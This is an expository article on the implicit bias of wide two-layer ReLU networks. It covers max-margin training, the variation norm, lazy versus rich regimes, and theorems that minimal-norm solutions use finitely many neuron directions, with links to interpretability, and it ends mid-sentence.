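# Max-margin and variation-norm biases toward few active neurons in two-layer networks

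## Wide two-layer networks and the case for discrete features

A two-layer neural network adds up the outputs of many simple units, called neurons, each of which responds to one weighted combination of the inputs. Theorists study it largely because it is about the smallest model with a hidden layer. It can be written in one line of algebra, yet training it produces behaviour that no linear model shows. For example, a network can start with a thousand neurons pointing in random directions and finish with nearly all of them pointing in a handful of directions.

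One body of theory shows that gradient descent, the standard training method, pushes certain networks toward classifying their training data by a wide margin. Another shows that the functions such networks can represent with the smallest variation norm need only finitely many neurons. Together, these results seem encouraging for people who try to understand networks by taking them apart, because a few directions look much like a short list of parts.

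### The network and its neurons

The network takes an input x, a list of numbers, and computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x), with σ(z) = max(0, z).

The width m is the number of neurons. Neuron j has input weights wⱼ and an output weight aⱼ, and wⱼ·x is the weighted sum of its inputs. The function σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which makes each neuron's output zero on one side of a flat boundary and linearly increasing on the other. The network is therefore piecewise linear and can bend only at these boundaries. By convention, x includes an extra entry that always equals 1, so the last entry of wⱼ acts as a bias that shifts the boundary away from the origin.

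A neuron with one real input, w = (3, −4) and a = 2 computes 2·max(0, 3x − 4). Doubling w to (6, −8) and halving a to 1 gives max(0, 6x − 8). Both functions bend at x = 4/3 and equal 4 at x = 2, and they agree everywhere else too. Multiplying w by any c > 0 and dividing a by c leaves the function unchanged, because σ(cz) = cσ(z).

A neuron can therefore be split into a direction and a scale. The vector (3, −4) has length 5, and factoring out that length rewrites the same neuron as 10·max(0, 0.6x − 0.8). The unit vector (0.6, −0.8) is the neuron's direction, which determines where it bends and on which side it is active. The factor 10, which is |a| times the length of w, only scales the output. The opposite direction, (−0.6, 0.8), bends at the same point but is active for smaller x, so it counts as a different direction. Rescaling does change the sum of the squared parameters, which is 29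 before the doubling and 101 after, so any training method that penalizes large parameters will treat the two versions differently.

Multiplying every parameter by c > 0 multiplies the output by c², because the a's and the w's each contribute a factor of c. A network is called homogeneous if this scaling multiplies its output by c^L for some L, and two-layer ReLU networks have L = 2. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, notes that deeper ReLU networks are also homogeneous if they have no skip connections and no biases after the first hidden layer.

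Next, the counting. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, of which 500 share a direction u₁, 300 share u₂ and 200 share u₃. Neurons with the same direction simply add, so the whole network collapses to

f(x) = c₁σ(u₁·x) + c₂σ(u₂·x) + c₃σ(u₃·x),

where each c is the sum of the neurons' sizes, with the signs of their output weights. Three neurons would compute the same function. Call a neuron active if its size |a|·‖w‖ in the trained network is not zero, and call the number of distinct directions among the active neurons the effective width. The width here is 1,000 and the effective width is 3. Had the 200 neurons along u₃ all shrunk to nothing, it would be 2. ("Active" often means that a neuron fires on some particular input. That is a separate matter.)

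The collapse does occur in actual training runs, but only approximately. Hardly any weight is exactly zero and no two directions are identical, so counting active neurons or distinct directions requires choosing a cutoff. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) trained a network of 1,000 neurons on nine data points and found that the neurons with non-negligible weights lined up along a small number of directions, which they call "effective width collapse".

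### Why the training method has a say

Training starts from random parameters θ and a loss L(θ), a number that measures how badly the network fits the data. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. If the steps become infinitely small, the zigzag turns into a smooth curve that obeys

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ),

and theorists call this gradient flow. As Bach and Chizat (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, explain, ordinary gradient descent is just the textbook way of approximating that curve in discrete steps. Most of the theorems are about the curve, which is easier to analyse.

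A wide network usually has far more parameters than training examples, so many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, and the loss alone does not determine which one training finds. Vardi points out that most of these solutions would do badly on new inputs, yet gradient methods tend to find ones that do well, even without a penalty for complexity. This tendency to reach some perfect fits rather than others is called implicit bias.

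A toy case shows how much the solution found by training can depend on details that look irrelevant. Suppose the linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ is fitted to a single data point, x = (1, 2) with target 5. Infinitely many coefficient pairs fit it exactly, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient flow that starts from zero can only move along the line through (1, 2). It converges to (1, 2), the solution of least Euclidean length.

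The same model can be trained on the same data with each coefficient written as a difference of two squares, βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ². Every p and q starts at the same value α, and gradient flow runs on them instead of on the coefficients. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the solution this reaches at every α. The fit is always perfect, but the coefficients depend on α. For very large α they are (1, 2) again. As α goes to zero, they approach the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, (0, 2.5), which uses only the second input. In between, the formula gives roughly (0.92, 2.04) at α = 1, (0.16, 2.42) at α = 0.1 and (0.02, 2.49) at α = 0.01.

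The size of α matters little with two coefficients, but with many it can determine whether the model generalizes from the available examples. If the target depends on only r of d inputs, the small-α solution needs on the order of r·log d examples to generalize, while the large-α solution needs on the order of d.

The large-α end is an instance of the kernel regime, also called lazy training, and the reason it exists is a matter of scaling. Let the parameters of a network with L = 2 start at size α, arranged so that the initial outputs cancel to zero. Moving the parameters by a small amount δ changes the output by about αδ, plus a correction of order δ². To fit labels of size 1 the parameters need to move only about 1/α, which relative to their starting size is 1/α². When α is large, the network has fitted the data before its neurons have noticeably turned. It then behaves like its first-order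 approximation around the starting point θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

which is linear in the parameters. The "kernel" is the inner product of these gradients at two inputs, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀). It stays fixed throughout training, and it determines what such a model can learn. A thousand random directions remain, near enough, the same thousand random directions.

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) compared the two regimes by training a 20-neuron network on 15 examples generated by a three-neuron network. With small initial weights, the neurons moved and lined up with the three true directions, while with large initial weights they barely moved. Both runs brought the training error close to zero, but in a 100-dimensional version the error on new data grew with the scale of the initial weights. The researchers also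 forced standard image classifiers into the lazy regime, and accuracy on the CIFAR-10 benchmark fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for one architecture and from 91.0% to 56.7% for another. They concluded that lazy training probably doesn't explain the successes of neural networks on hard tasks.

The effect of increasing the width m depends on the factor in front of the sum. If that factor is 1/√m, growing the width leads to lazy training. With a factor of 1/m, the neurons keep moving however many there are, and the limit, called the mean-field limit, describes training as the motion of a whole distribution of neurons. The discussion below of neurons gathering in a few directions assumes that they move.

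### The argument in four premises

The argument is easiest to state for classification, where each label yᵢ is +1 or −1 and the network classifies an example correctly when yᵢf(xᵢ) is positive. The margin is the smallest of these values over the training set. Because the network is homogeneous, scaling up the parameters can increase the margin, so margins are comparable only at a fixed parameter size. The usual loss, the average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))), never reaches zero, and once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the parameters always lowers it further. The parameters therefore grow without end, so the argument concerns the proportions they settle into.

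The argument then runs:

1. Training drives the network toward a large margin for its parameter size.
2. The largest margin is attained by a function of minimal variation norm, meaning one that gets by with the least total weight over neuron directions while still keeping every yᵢf(xᵢ) at 1 or more.
3. Such functions use finitely many neuron directions.
4. Those directions are the network's features.

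Therefore, the features of wide networks are discrete and separable.

A feature here is a property of the input that the network computes and uses. Features are discrete if we can list them one by one, rather than finding a continuum in which each shades into the next. They are separable if we can study, change or delete one without having to deal with the rest at the same time.

Much of this argument is already in the literature. For the first premise, Vardi cites theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky showing that once gradient flow on a homogeneous network brings the loss low enough, the parameters converge in direction to a KKT point of the margin problem, which is a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum.

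Bach and Chizat come close to stating the other three. They consider infinitely wide two-layer networks with both layers trained, and report that if the trained function converges (up to scale), its limit separates the data with minimum variation norm. They add that this norm favours solutions supported on a finite number of directions, which "can be seen as features learned by the algorithm". Liang and colleagues also call the directions "learned features", but they study regression, using noisy training and a penalty on large weights.

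### Why anyone would want it to be true

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have the most to gain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes their field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Many of them are motivated by safety, because a behavioural test covers only the situations somebody thought to test, and a model could behave well in those for the wrong reasons. Studying the mechanism might reveal this, but only if the mechanism can be divided into pieces of a manageable size.

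*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this property decomposability. If the parts of a representation make sense independently of each other, a person can reason about the model without holding all of it in mind. The paper remarks that it would be very convenient if single neurons matched single features, but that this seems to be rare in large language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The four-premise argument would avoid this problem, at least for wide two-layer networks, because one could train the network, group its neurons by direction, and read off the list of features. It would also fit the paper's working definition of a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network reliably dedicates a neuron to.

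Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a mathematical theory of training to give interpretability a firmer foundation. A proof that training yields separable features would be a good example. Researchers also still study networks neuron by neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons of a language model are enough to control its behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

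### What would count as evidence

The premises are different kinds of claims, so evidence for one may not support the next. The first is about which solution training approaches. It can be tested with theorems about gradient flow and with experiments that track the margin, divided by the appropriate power of parameter size, during training. These experiments have to run for a long time because, as Vardi notes, even a linear classifier's distance to the maximum-margin solution generally shrinks only like one over the logarithm of the number of steps.

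The second premise equates an optimization problem over parameters with one over functions. Establishing this requires a proof, not a training run, and the proof's assumptions about width need to be checked. The third premise also requires a proof, preferably one that bounds the number of directions, since a finite number can still exceed the number of data points. A network that finishes training with three directions illustrates the third premise but doesn't establish it, because neurons can also align for reasons unrelated to minimal norm.

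The fourth premise depends first on what "feature" means. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), interpretability researchers use the word for at least four things: single neurons, directions in the space of a layer's activations, entries in a dictionary that a second network learns from those activations, and components of a circuit. If a feature is defined as a neuron direction, the premise is true by definition but doesn't establish whether the network uses that direction as a unit. If a feature has to be something the network computes and uses, the premise needs causal evidence, which requires intervening on the supposed feature and seeing what changes.

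Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) give an idea of what this looks like in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, they found six neurons, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They used the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes, to measure how far deleting neurons shifts the model's predictions. Deleting the six neurons gave a median shift of 4.99. When they instead kept only those six and four others that matter on a large share of all inputs, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median shift was 0.053. So on most such prompts the six neurons are necessary for the behaviour and, together with the other four, close to sufficient within those layers.

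The counterpart in a two-layer network would be to delete every neuron that shares one direction and check whether the network loses one identifiable ability, then to keep only those neurons and check whether it retains that ability.

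## The variation norm: what weight decay charges for a function

Training adjusts the parameters aⱼ and wⱼ, so the second premise of the argument must translate a preference for small parameters into a preference for certain functions. The variation norm makes that preference exact. We can derive it in a few lines of algebra from weight decay, one of the most common techniques in machine learning.

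Weight decay adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss, so that training minimizes

L(θ) + λ · ½ Σⱼ (aⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖²),

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The cost of a function, leaving λ aside, is the smallest penalty of any network that computes it.

### From squares to absolute values

For a single neuron,

½(a² + ‖w‖²) = |a|‖w‖ + ½(|a| − ‖w‖)².

Rescaling the neuron leaves the product |a|‖w‖ unchanged, so only the last term can shrink, and it reaches zero when |a| = ‖w‖. With a = 4 and ‖w‖ = 1, the penalty is ½(16 + 1) = 8.5. Rescaling the same neuron to a = ‖w‖ = 2 lowers the penalty to ½(4 + 4) = 4. The smallest possible penalty equals the neuron's scale, |a|‖w‖, which was 10 for the earlier example with w = (3, −4) and a = 2.

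Once every neuron is balanced, the penalty on the whole network is

Σⱼ |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖,

known as the path norm. The squares have become absolute values, which makes this an ℓ1 penalty, the kind statisticians use when they want most coefficients to be exactly zero. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, treat training with weight decay and training with the path norm as equivalent problems. The observation goes back at least to *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), which showed that weight decay on both layers amounts to an ℓ1 penalty on the output weights of an infinitely wide network, as long as the actual network has more neurons than there are data points.

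The same algebra applies to the toy model whose coefficients were differences of two squares, where the minimum of p² + q² for a given β = p² − q² is |β|.

### Measures over directions

Write each neuron as a unit direction uⱼ with a signed size cⱼ = aⱼ‖wⱼ‖. The function then depends only on how much signed weight sits at each direction. A measure μ on the sphere of directions records exactly this. For a finite network it consists of separate lumps, called atoms, while an infinitely wide network can also smear weight continuously over a region. In both cases

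f(x) = ∫ σ(u·x) dμ(u).

The total mass |μ| adds up the weight regardless of sign. For atoms at distinct directions it is just the sum of the |cⱼ|.

Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, defines the variation norm, or F1 norm, as the least total mass of any measure that represents f:

‖f‖_F1 = min |μ| over all μ with f(x) = ∫ σ(u·x) dμ(u).

The definition includes the word "least" because different measures can represent the same function. Yang and Zhou (2023) give a simple example in *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*. If all inputs have length at most 1, a neuron with a sufficiently negative bias never activates, so it adds mass but no output. They also show that if a network of a given width can represent a function, restricting the network to that width raises the least path norm by at most a factor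 of three. They leave open whether a spread-out measure can ever represent a finite network's function with less mass than atoms can.

Some papers report norms twice as large. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) put the whole parameter vector (w, a) on a unit sphere, where a balanced neuron has |a| = ‖w‖ = 1/√2. Its output has size ½, so one unit of output requires two units of mass. They prove that their norm is exactly twice Bach's and that its minimizing measures use only balanced neurons.

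This definition already establishes most of the second premise. If the network is wide enough to represent the solution, finding the smallest parameters that keep every yᵢf(xᵢ) at 1 or more is equivalent to finding the function of least F1 norm that meets the same constraints. This equivalence is between global minimizers, and it doesn't show that training reaches one.

### Copies cost nothing extra

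The balanced neuron with a = ‖w‖ = 2 has a penalty of 4. It can be replaced with two identical neurons that have a = ‖w‖ = √2. Each produces half the original output and has a penalty of 2, so the function and the total penalty stay the same. With k copies, each has a = ‖w‖ = 2/√k and a penalty of 4/k, so the total is 4 for any k. The measure also stays the same, with a mass of 4 at one direction.

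Minimizing the norm can therefore limit the number of directions but not the number of neurons, so a trained network with a thousand nonzero neurons could still be a minimal-norm solution. In *On Sparsity in Overparametrised Shallow ReLU Networks*, de Dios and Bruna (2020) accordingly call a measure "effectively supported on n points" if its neurons lie along at most n directions, however many share each one.

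A small norm doesn't guarantee few directions either. A total mass of 4 can be concentrated at one direction or split into lumps of 0.01 at 400 different directions. Bach also distinguishes the number of neurons from the sum of their sizes, which is what the norm measures. Showing that minimal-norm solutions need only finitely many directions takes a further argument, which relies on there being finitely many data points to fit.

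### Training only the output weights

Suppose the input weights stay at their random starting directions and only the output weights train. No neuron can rebalance itself any more, so a squared penalty on the output weights stays squared. In the limit of infinite width, let τ be the uniform distribution over directions and g(u) the density of output weight at direction u, so that

f(x) = ∫ σ(u·x) g(u) dτ(u).

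The F1 norm is the infimum of ∫|g| dτ over all densities g that represent or approximate f in this way. The F2 norm is the minimum of √(∫g² dτ). It is the norm of the kernel method with kernel K(x, x′) = ∫ σ(u·x)σ(u·x′) dτ(u). Chizat and Bach show that gradient descent on the output weights alone maximizes the margin relative to this norm.

Squaring the density makes the F2 norm larger when weight is concentrated. If a total weight of 1 is spread evenly over the whole sphere, g = 1 everywhere and both integrals are 1. If the same weight covers only 1% of the sphere, g = 100 there. The first integral is still 1, but the second is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which gives an F2 norm of 10. At 0.01% of the sphere the F2 norm is 100, and it grows without limit as the patch shrinks to a point. A single neuron of size 1 thus has an F1 norm of at most 1, but Bach notes that in general it has no finite F2 norm.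 So every function with a finite F2 norm also has a finite F1 norm, but the converse is false.

Choosing a cleverer kernel would not remove the difference. Any norm that comes from a kernel obeys the parallelogram law, ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖². Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, test this on two neurons of size 1 that bend along different boundaries. Their sum and their difference both have norm 2, so the left side is 8 and the right side is 4. (They use a close variant of the F1 norm.)

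Chizat and Bach saw this contrast when they trained networks of 1,000 ReLU neurons to separate two classes of points in the plane. The boundary between the classes was made of straight pieces with corners when they trained both layers, and was a smooth curve when they trained only the output layer.

It also affects how much data a method needs. Parhi and Nowak consider noisy samples of a function with bounded norm in another close variant of F1. For a network that truly minimizes the weight-decay objective, the worst-case squared error falls as N^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of samples and d the number of inputs. For linear methods, including kernel methods, it can fall no faster than N^(−3/(d+3)). With ten inputs, halving the error takes about 3.4 times as much data at the first rate and about 20 times as much at the second.

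But the F1 problem is much harder to solve directly than the F2 problem, which is an ordinary convex one. Bach describes an algorithm for F1 that builds the function by repeatedly adding the most useful neuron, and finding that neuron is NP-hard for ReLUs.

### Curvature on the line

For functions of one real input, the norm can be described equivalently by the function's shape, without referring to neurons. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) derive this description in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* for networks whose biases are not penalized, which changes the numbers as explained below.

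Under their convention a neuron of size c is either c·σ(x − b), which is on to the right of b, or c·σ(b − x), which is on to the left. In both cases the slope of the function rises by c as x passes b. The total size of the neurons must therefore be at least the total amount by which the slope changes, which is ∫|f″(x)| dx. (For a function with corners, f″ has a spike at each corner, and the integral adds up the jumps in slope.) The full answer has a second term:

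cost of f = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The straight line f(x) = x has no curvature, but its variation norm is 2. A ReLU network can represent it only by combining neurons, as σ(x) − σ(−x), and the norm equals the sum of the slopes at the two ends, 1 + 1.

In the proof, let R and L be the weights of the right-facing and left-facing neurons at a bend b. The function fixes R + L, which is the change of slope at b, but leaves R − L free. The penalty at b is |R| + |L|, which equals the larger of |R + L| and |R − L|. Only the right-facing neurons are active far to the right, and only the left-facing ones far to the left, so the differences R − L over all bends must add up to f′(−∞) + f′(+∞). If that sum is no larger in size than the total curvature, one can distribute the differences over the bends without raising the penalty at any of them. Otherwise the end slopes determine the total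 penalty.

A function can have a small variation norm even if no finite network computes it exactly. The bell curve exp(−x²/2) is an example. Its slope rises from 0 to 0.607, falls to −0.607 and returns to 0, so its norm is about 2.43. Under this convention, a gradual change of slope counts the same as an abrupt one of equal size, which later allows different solutions to have equal norms.

The freedom in R − L also means that a function need not determine its neurons' directions. For example, the function that is 0 between −1 and 1 and rises outward with slope 1 on either side can be written as σ(x − 1) + σ(−x − 1), with both neurons facing outward. It can also be written as σ(1 − x) + σ(x + 1) − 2, with both facing inward and a free constant subtracted. Both networks have the minimum penalty, 2, and bend in the same places, but they have no direction in common. This is a difficulty for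 anyone who hopes to read the features off as a list of directions.

### Several inputs

With more than one input, a neuron bends the function along a hyperplane, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. Computing a function's variation norm requires working out how much bending belongs to each hyperplane, even though the hyperplanes cross each other. CT scanning involves a related problem, reconstructing an image from totals along lines through the body. It relies on the Radon transform, which replaces a function by its totals over all hyperplanes. Ongie and colleagues apply this transform to networks.

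They start from the Laplacian Δf, the sum of the second derivatives in each coordinate. For a single neuron it is zero except on the neuron's own hyperplane. For a whole network, its value at a point x collects the weights of all the hyperplanes that pass through x. To undo this mixing, they apply a sharpening filter, which is a power of the Laplacian, and then the Radon transform, written 𝓡. The result is the weight on each hyperplane, and the total of its absolute values is

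‖f‖_R = γ ∫ |𝓡{(−Δ)^((d+1)/2) f}|, with γ = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)),

where the integral runs over all orientations and offsets. For d = 1 this is just ∫|f″|. The formula applies to functions that are smooth enough and die away fast enough, and the paper extends the definition to the rest by a duality argument. For a finite network with unit input weights and no two neurons on the same hyperplane, the result is again the sum of the |aⱼ|.

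The formula leaves out the function's linear part, as if the network had an unpenalized linear unit (a "skip connection"). Without that unit, the penalty lies between max(‖f‖_R, 2‖∇f(∞)‖) and ‖f‖_R + 2‖∇f(∞)‖, where ∇f(∞) is the average gradient far from the origin. In one dimension, the penalty equals the lower bound. In two dimensions, it can exceed the lower bound. For example, |x₁| + x₂ has a penalty of 4, which is the upper bound, while the lower bound is 2. Reversing a neuron's direction changes the function's slope only along that direction, so the neurons that form |x₁| can't also supply the slope in x₂.

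Narrow bumps have large variation norms. In three dimensions, a bump of height 1 and radius ε with the profile (1 − r²)², where r is the distance from its centre divided by ε, has a variation norm of about 46.3/ε, so halving the radius doubles the norm. Minimizing the norm therefore discourages fitting a separate spike at every data point.

Some simple-looking functions have an infinite variation norm. The tent max(0, 1 − |x|) on the line has a norm of 4, because its slope changes by 1, 2 and 1 in absolute value. The analogous pyramid in the plane, max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|), has an infinite norm because its edges end, whereas a single neuron bends along a line that crosses the whole plane. Yet a small network with two hidden layers computes the pyramid exactly. A low variation norm therefore means that a network with one hidden layer can represent a function with small weights, which isn't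 the same as the function being simple in general.

### Whether the biases count

The function-space formulas above leave the biases out of the penalty, but the derivation from weight decay included them by treating each bias as part of w. For the neuron 10·max(0, 0.6x − 0.8), the penalty is 10 if it includes the bias. Otherwise it is 6, the change in the neuron's slope.

In general, a neuron that changes the slope by 1 at x = t has w = (1, −t), with length √(1 + t²). Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, prove that, with a free linear part, counting the biases turns the cost on the line into

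∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx.

With the bias penalty, a unit change of slope adds 1 to the norm at the origin and about 10.05 at x = 10. Without the penalty, it adds 1 everywhere, and shifting all the data sideways makes no difference. The penalty makes the norm depend on both the choice of origin and the units of x. Bach's version reduces the dependence on units by appending a bound R on input size, rather than 1, to each input.

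Whether the hidden biases are penalized decides whether the minimal-norm fit on the line is unique. Savarese and colleagues leave them unpenalized and warn that penalizing them would substantially change their results. Ongie and colleagues and Parhi and Nowak also leave them unpenalized. Bach, Chizat and Bach, Yang and Zhou, and de Dios and Bruna penalize them, as does *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026), which applies weight decay to every parameter.

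Boursier and Flammarion argue that the norm should include the biases when training has no explicit penalty, because gradient descent updates them by the same rule as the other weights. The definition of the margin for a homogeneous network also supports including them, since the margin is normalized by the size of w, which includes the biases whenever they are part of w.

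## Why minimal-norm solutions use finitely many neurons

The third premise, that functions of least variation norm use finitely many neuron directions, combines two theorems. The representer theorem holds for nearly any activation function and guarantees that at least one of the minimal-norm networks fitting n data points has n atoms or fewer. A stronger theorem covers every minimal-norm network, but it requires ReLU neurons and penalized biases, and it guarantees only that the number of atoms is finite, with a bound that can be far larger than n. The difference matters because training may end at a network with more than n atoms.

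Both theorems concern the same problem: find the measure μ over directions with the least total mass |μ| that satisfies

∫ σ(u·xᵢ) dμ(u) = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n.

In classification, the constraint is yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 instead. Any minimizer of this problem is also a minimal-norm fit to its own outputs on the data, because a network with the same outputs and a smaller norm would also meet the margin constraints. Any property that holds for every minimal-norm fit therefore holds for the classification minimizer too.

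### At least one solution has at most n atoms

The constraints involve a neuron only through its outputs on the data, which we can list as a vector

k(u) = (σ(u·x₁), …, σ(u·xₙ)).

A network with atoms u₁, …, u_N of signed sizes c₁, …, c_N fits the data when c₁k(u₁) + … + c_N k(u_N) = y.

Suppose a minimal-norm network has more than n atoms. The vectors k(uⱼ) in ℝⁿ are then linearly dependent, so some numbers dⱼ, not all zero, satisfy Σ dⱼk(uⱼ) = 0. Changing every coefficient cⱼ to cⱼ + t·dⱼ therefore leaves the outputs on the data unchanged. The norm Σ|cⱼ + t·dⱼ| is linear in t until some coefficient changes sign, and its slope must be zero, because otherwise a small change in t would bring the norm below its minimum. So we can move t until a coefficient reaches zero, which removes an atom while keeping the same fit and norm. Repeating this until the remaining vectors are linearly independent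 leaves at most n atoms.

A small example shows the procedure at work. Take one input and two data points, x = −√3 and x = √3, both with target 2. Consider a network with three atoms:

| Direction (slope, bias) | Output at −√3 | Output at √3 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), a constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (√3/2, 1/2), facing right | 0 | 2 | ½ |
| (−√3/2, 1/2), facing left | 2 | 0 | ½ |

It fits both points at a cost of 2, using more atoms than there are data points. Twice the constant neuron's outputs equals the sum of the other two neurons' outputs, so the sizes 1 + 2t, ½ − t and ½ − t fit as well, and they always add up to 2. At t = ½ only the constant neuron is left. At t = −½ it has vanished, and the two sloping neurons remain with size 1 each. These are different functions, since at x = 0 the constant network outputs 2 and the other outputs 1. (The dual certificate below confirms that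 no network fits these points for less than 2.)

A measure that spreads its weight over a region has no separate atoms to remove, so this case needs a geometric version of the argument. Let M be the least mass that fits the data. The output vectors that networks of mass at most M can produce form a convex set in n dimensions, and its extreme points all have the form ±M·k(u). The target vector y lies on the boundary of this set, because otherwise a smaller mass would fit the data. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point in the set is a convex combination of at most n + 1 extreme points. A boundary point lies on a flat face with at most n − 1 dimensions, so n extreme points are enough for y.

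The result is older than its use for neural networks. Boyer, Chambolle and colleagues (2018), in *On Representer Theorems and Convex Regularization*, trace it to the 1940s, when Zuhovickii proved that some solution has no more atoms than there are measurements. Fisher and Jerome sharpened this in 1975 by showing that every extreme point of the solution set has this form. An extreme point is a solution that is not a mixture of two others. In the example, the one-atom and two-atom networks at the ends are extreme points, and the three-atom networks are mixtures of those two. Boyer and colleagues extend the result to general convex penalties. They also point out that applying a related theorem by Dubins directly gives a bound that is one atom too high.

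The name "representer theorem" comes from kernel methods, where such a theorem also reduces an infinite-dimensional search to n functions. Bach, who derived the n-atom bound for neural networks, stresses that the n functions in a kernel method are known in advance, one for each data point, whereas the n directions for the variation norm could be anywhere on the sphere. Finding those directions is the hard part of the problem.

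These proofs also assume that the set of possible neurons is compact (here, closed and bounded). Unit vectors that include the bias satisfy this. If the biases are not penalized, however, a neuron can bend arbitrarily far from the origin, so a sequence of networks with ever smaller norms could move a bend toward infinity and never reach a minimum. In *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, Parhi and Nowak (2020) proved that a minimum still exists, using the norm based on the Radon transform. With d inputs and an unpenalized linear part, n − (d + 1) neurons are enough, provided the data are varied enough to determine a linear function. For ten points in the plane, this gives seven neurons. In *What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn?*, Parhi and Nowak (2021) also penalized the linear part, and the bound returned to n.

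### Merging neurons that agree on the data

Other minimizers may still have many more atoms, or weight spread over a whole region. De Dios and Bruna ruled out the second possibility for ReLU networks with penalized biases. The main idea of their proof is that two neurons with the same activation pattern can always be replaced by something with a smaller norm.

Consider a network with two inputs, no bias, and two neurons along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each neuron contributes 1 to the norm, for a total of 2. Suppose each data point activates both neurons or neither. At (3, 2) they output 3 and 2, which add up to 5, and at (−1, −4) they both output 0. A single neuron with w = (1, 1) and output weight 1 also gives 5 and 0, but it contributes only the length of (1, 1), about 1.41. The merged network fits the data equally well with a smaller norm, so the original network can't have had the least norm.

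Two neurons with the same activation pattern satisfy σ(w·xᵢ) + σ(w′·xᵢ) = σ((w + w′)·xᵢ) at every data point. If w and w′ point in different directions, the length of w + w′ is less than the sum of their lengths, so merging the neurons reduces the total norm.

Merging the two neurons preserves the network's outputs on the training points but can change them elsewhere. At (3, −2), which isn't in the data, the original pair outputs 3 and the merged neuron outputs 1.

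If the output weights are 1 and −1, the two vectors can't simply be added, but they can still be shortened. Only the difference between them affects the outputs on the data. Subtracting (0.1, 0.1) from both leaves that difference unchanged and reduces each vector's length from 1 to about 0.91. A small enough shift doesn't change either neuron's pattern.

A minimal-norm network can therefore have at most one atom for each activation pattern, which records whether a neuron is on, off, or exactly at its bend at each data point. By the same reasoning, weight spread continuously over neurons with the same pattern can be replaced by a single atom at its centre of mass. Since n data points allow only finitely many patterns, every minimizer has finitely many atoms.

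de Dios and Bruna also show that all minimizers share the same direction within each region of constant pattern. If two minimizers used different directions there, their average would also be a minimizer, but with two atoms in one region, which merging excludes. Minimizers can thus differ only in how they distribute weight over a fixed finite list of directions. In the example with x = ±√3, this list has three entries. If the list were known, finding the sizes would be a finite linear program.

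The result also holds for fits that trade accuracy against the norm, for any penalty strength λ > 0, and for some training without an explicit penalty. Blanc and colleagues had shown that adding fresh noise to the labels at each step of stochastic gradient descent makes the parameters drift toward fits with small average squared gradients. De Dios and Bruna show that this acts as a penalty on each ReLU neuron equal to |a| times the root mean square of σ(w·x) over the data. Merging neurons lowers this penalty too, as long as each neuron is active on enough data points for its outputs there to determine its weights.

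### The dual certificate

Del Grande, Brune and Carioni (2026), in *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks*, prove finiteness in a different way, which also shows where the atoms lie and gives a test for optimality. Give each data point a weight pᵢ, positive or negative, and define a function on unit vectors w by

η(w) = Σ pᵢσ(w·xᵢ).

Suppose η stays between −1 and 1 everywhere. Then every measure μ that fits the data satisfies

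Σ pᵢyᵢ = ∫ η(u) dμ(u) ≤ |μ|.

The equality follows from substituting the constraint for yᵢ and exchanging the sum with the integral. So Σ pᵢyᵢ is a lower bound on the norm of any fit. If a network's norm equals this bound, no other fit has a smaller norm. All of its positive weight must then be at directions where η = 1 and all of its negative weight where η = −1, since weight anywhere else would make the inequality strict. Such an η is called a dual certificate, and by convex duality one exists for every minimizer.

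In the example with x = ±√3, setting both pᵢ to ½ works. For a neuron that is on only at √3, η(w) = ½ w·(√3, 1), which is at most 1 because (√3, 1) has length 2. The same bound holds for a neuron that is on only at −√3. For a neuron that is on at both points, η(w) is the bias entry of w, which is also at most 1. The lower bound is ½·2 + ½·2 = 2, so all the networks in the example are minimal.

Finiteness follows from the shape of η. Inside a region of constant activation pattern, each σ(w·xᵢ) is either w·xᵢ or zero, so

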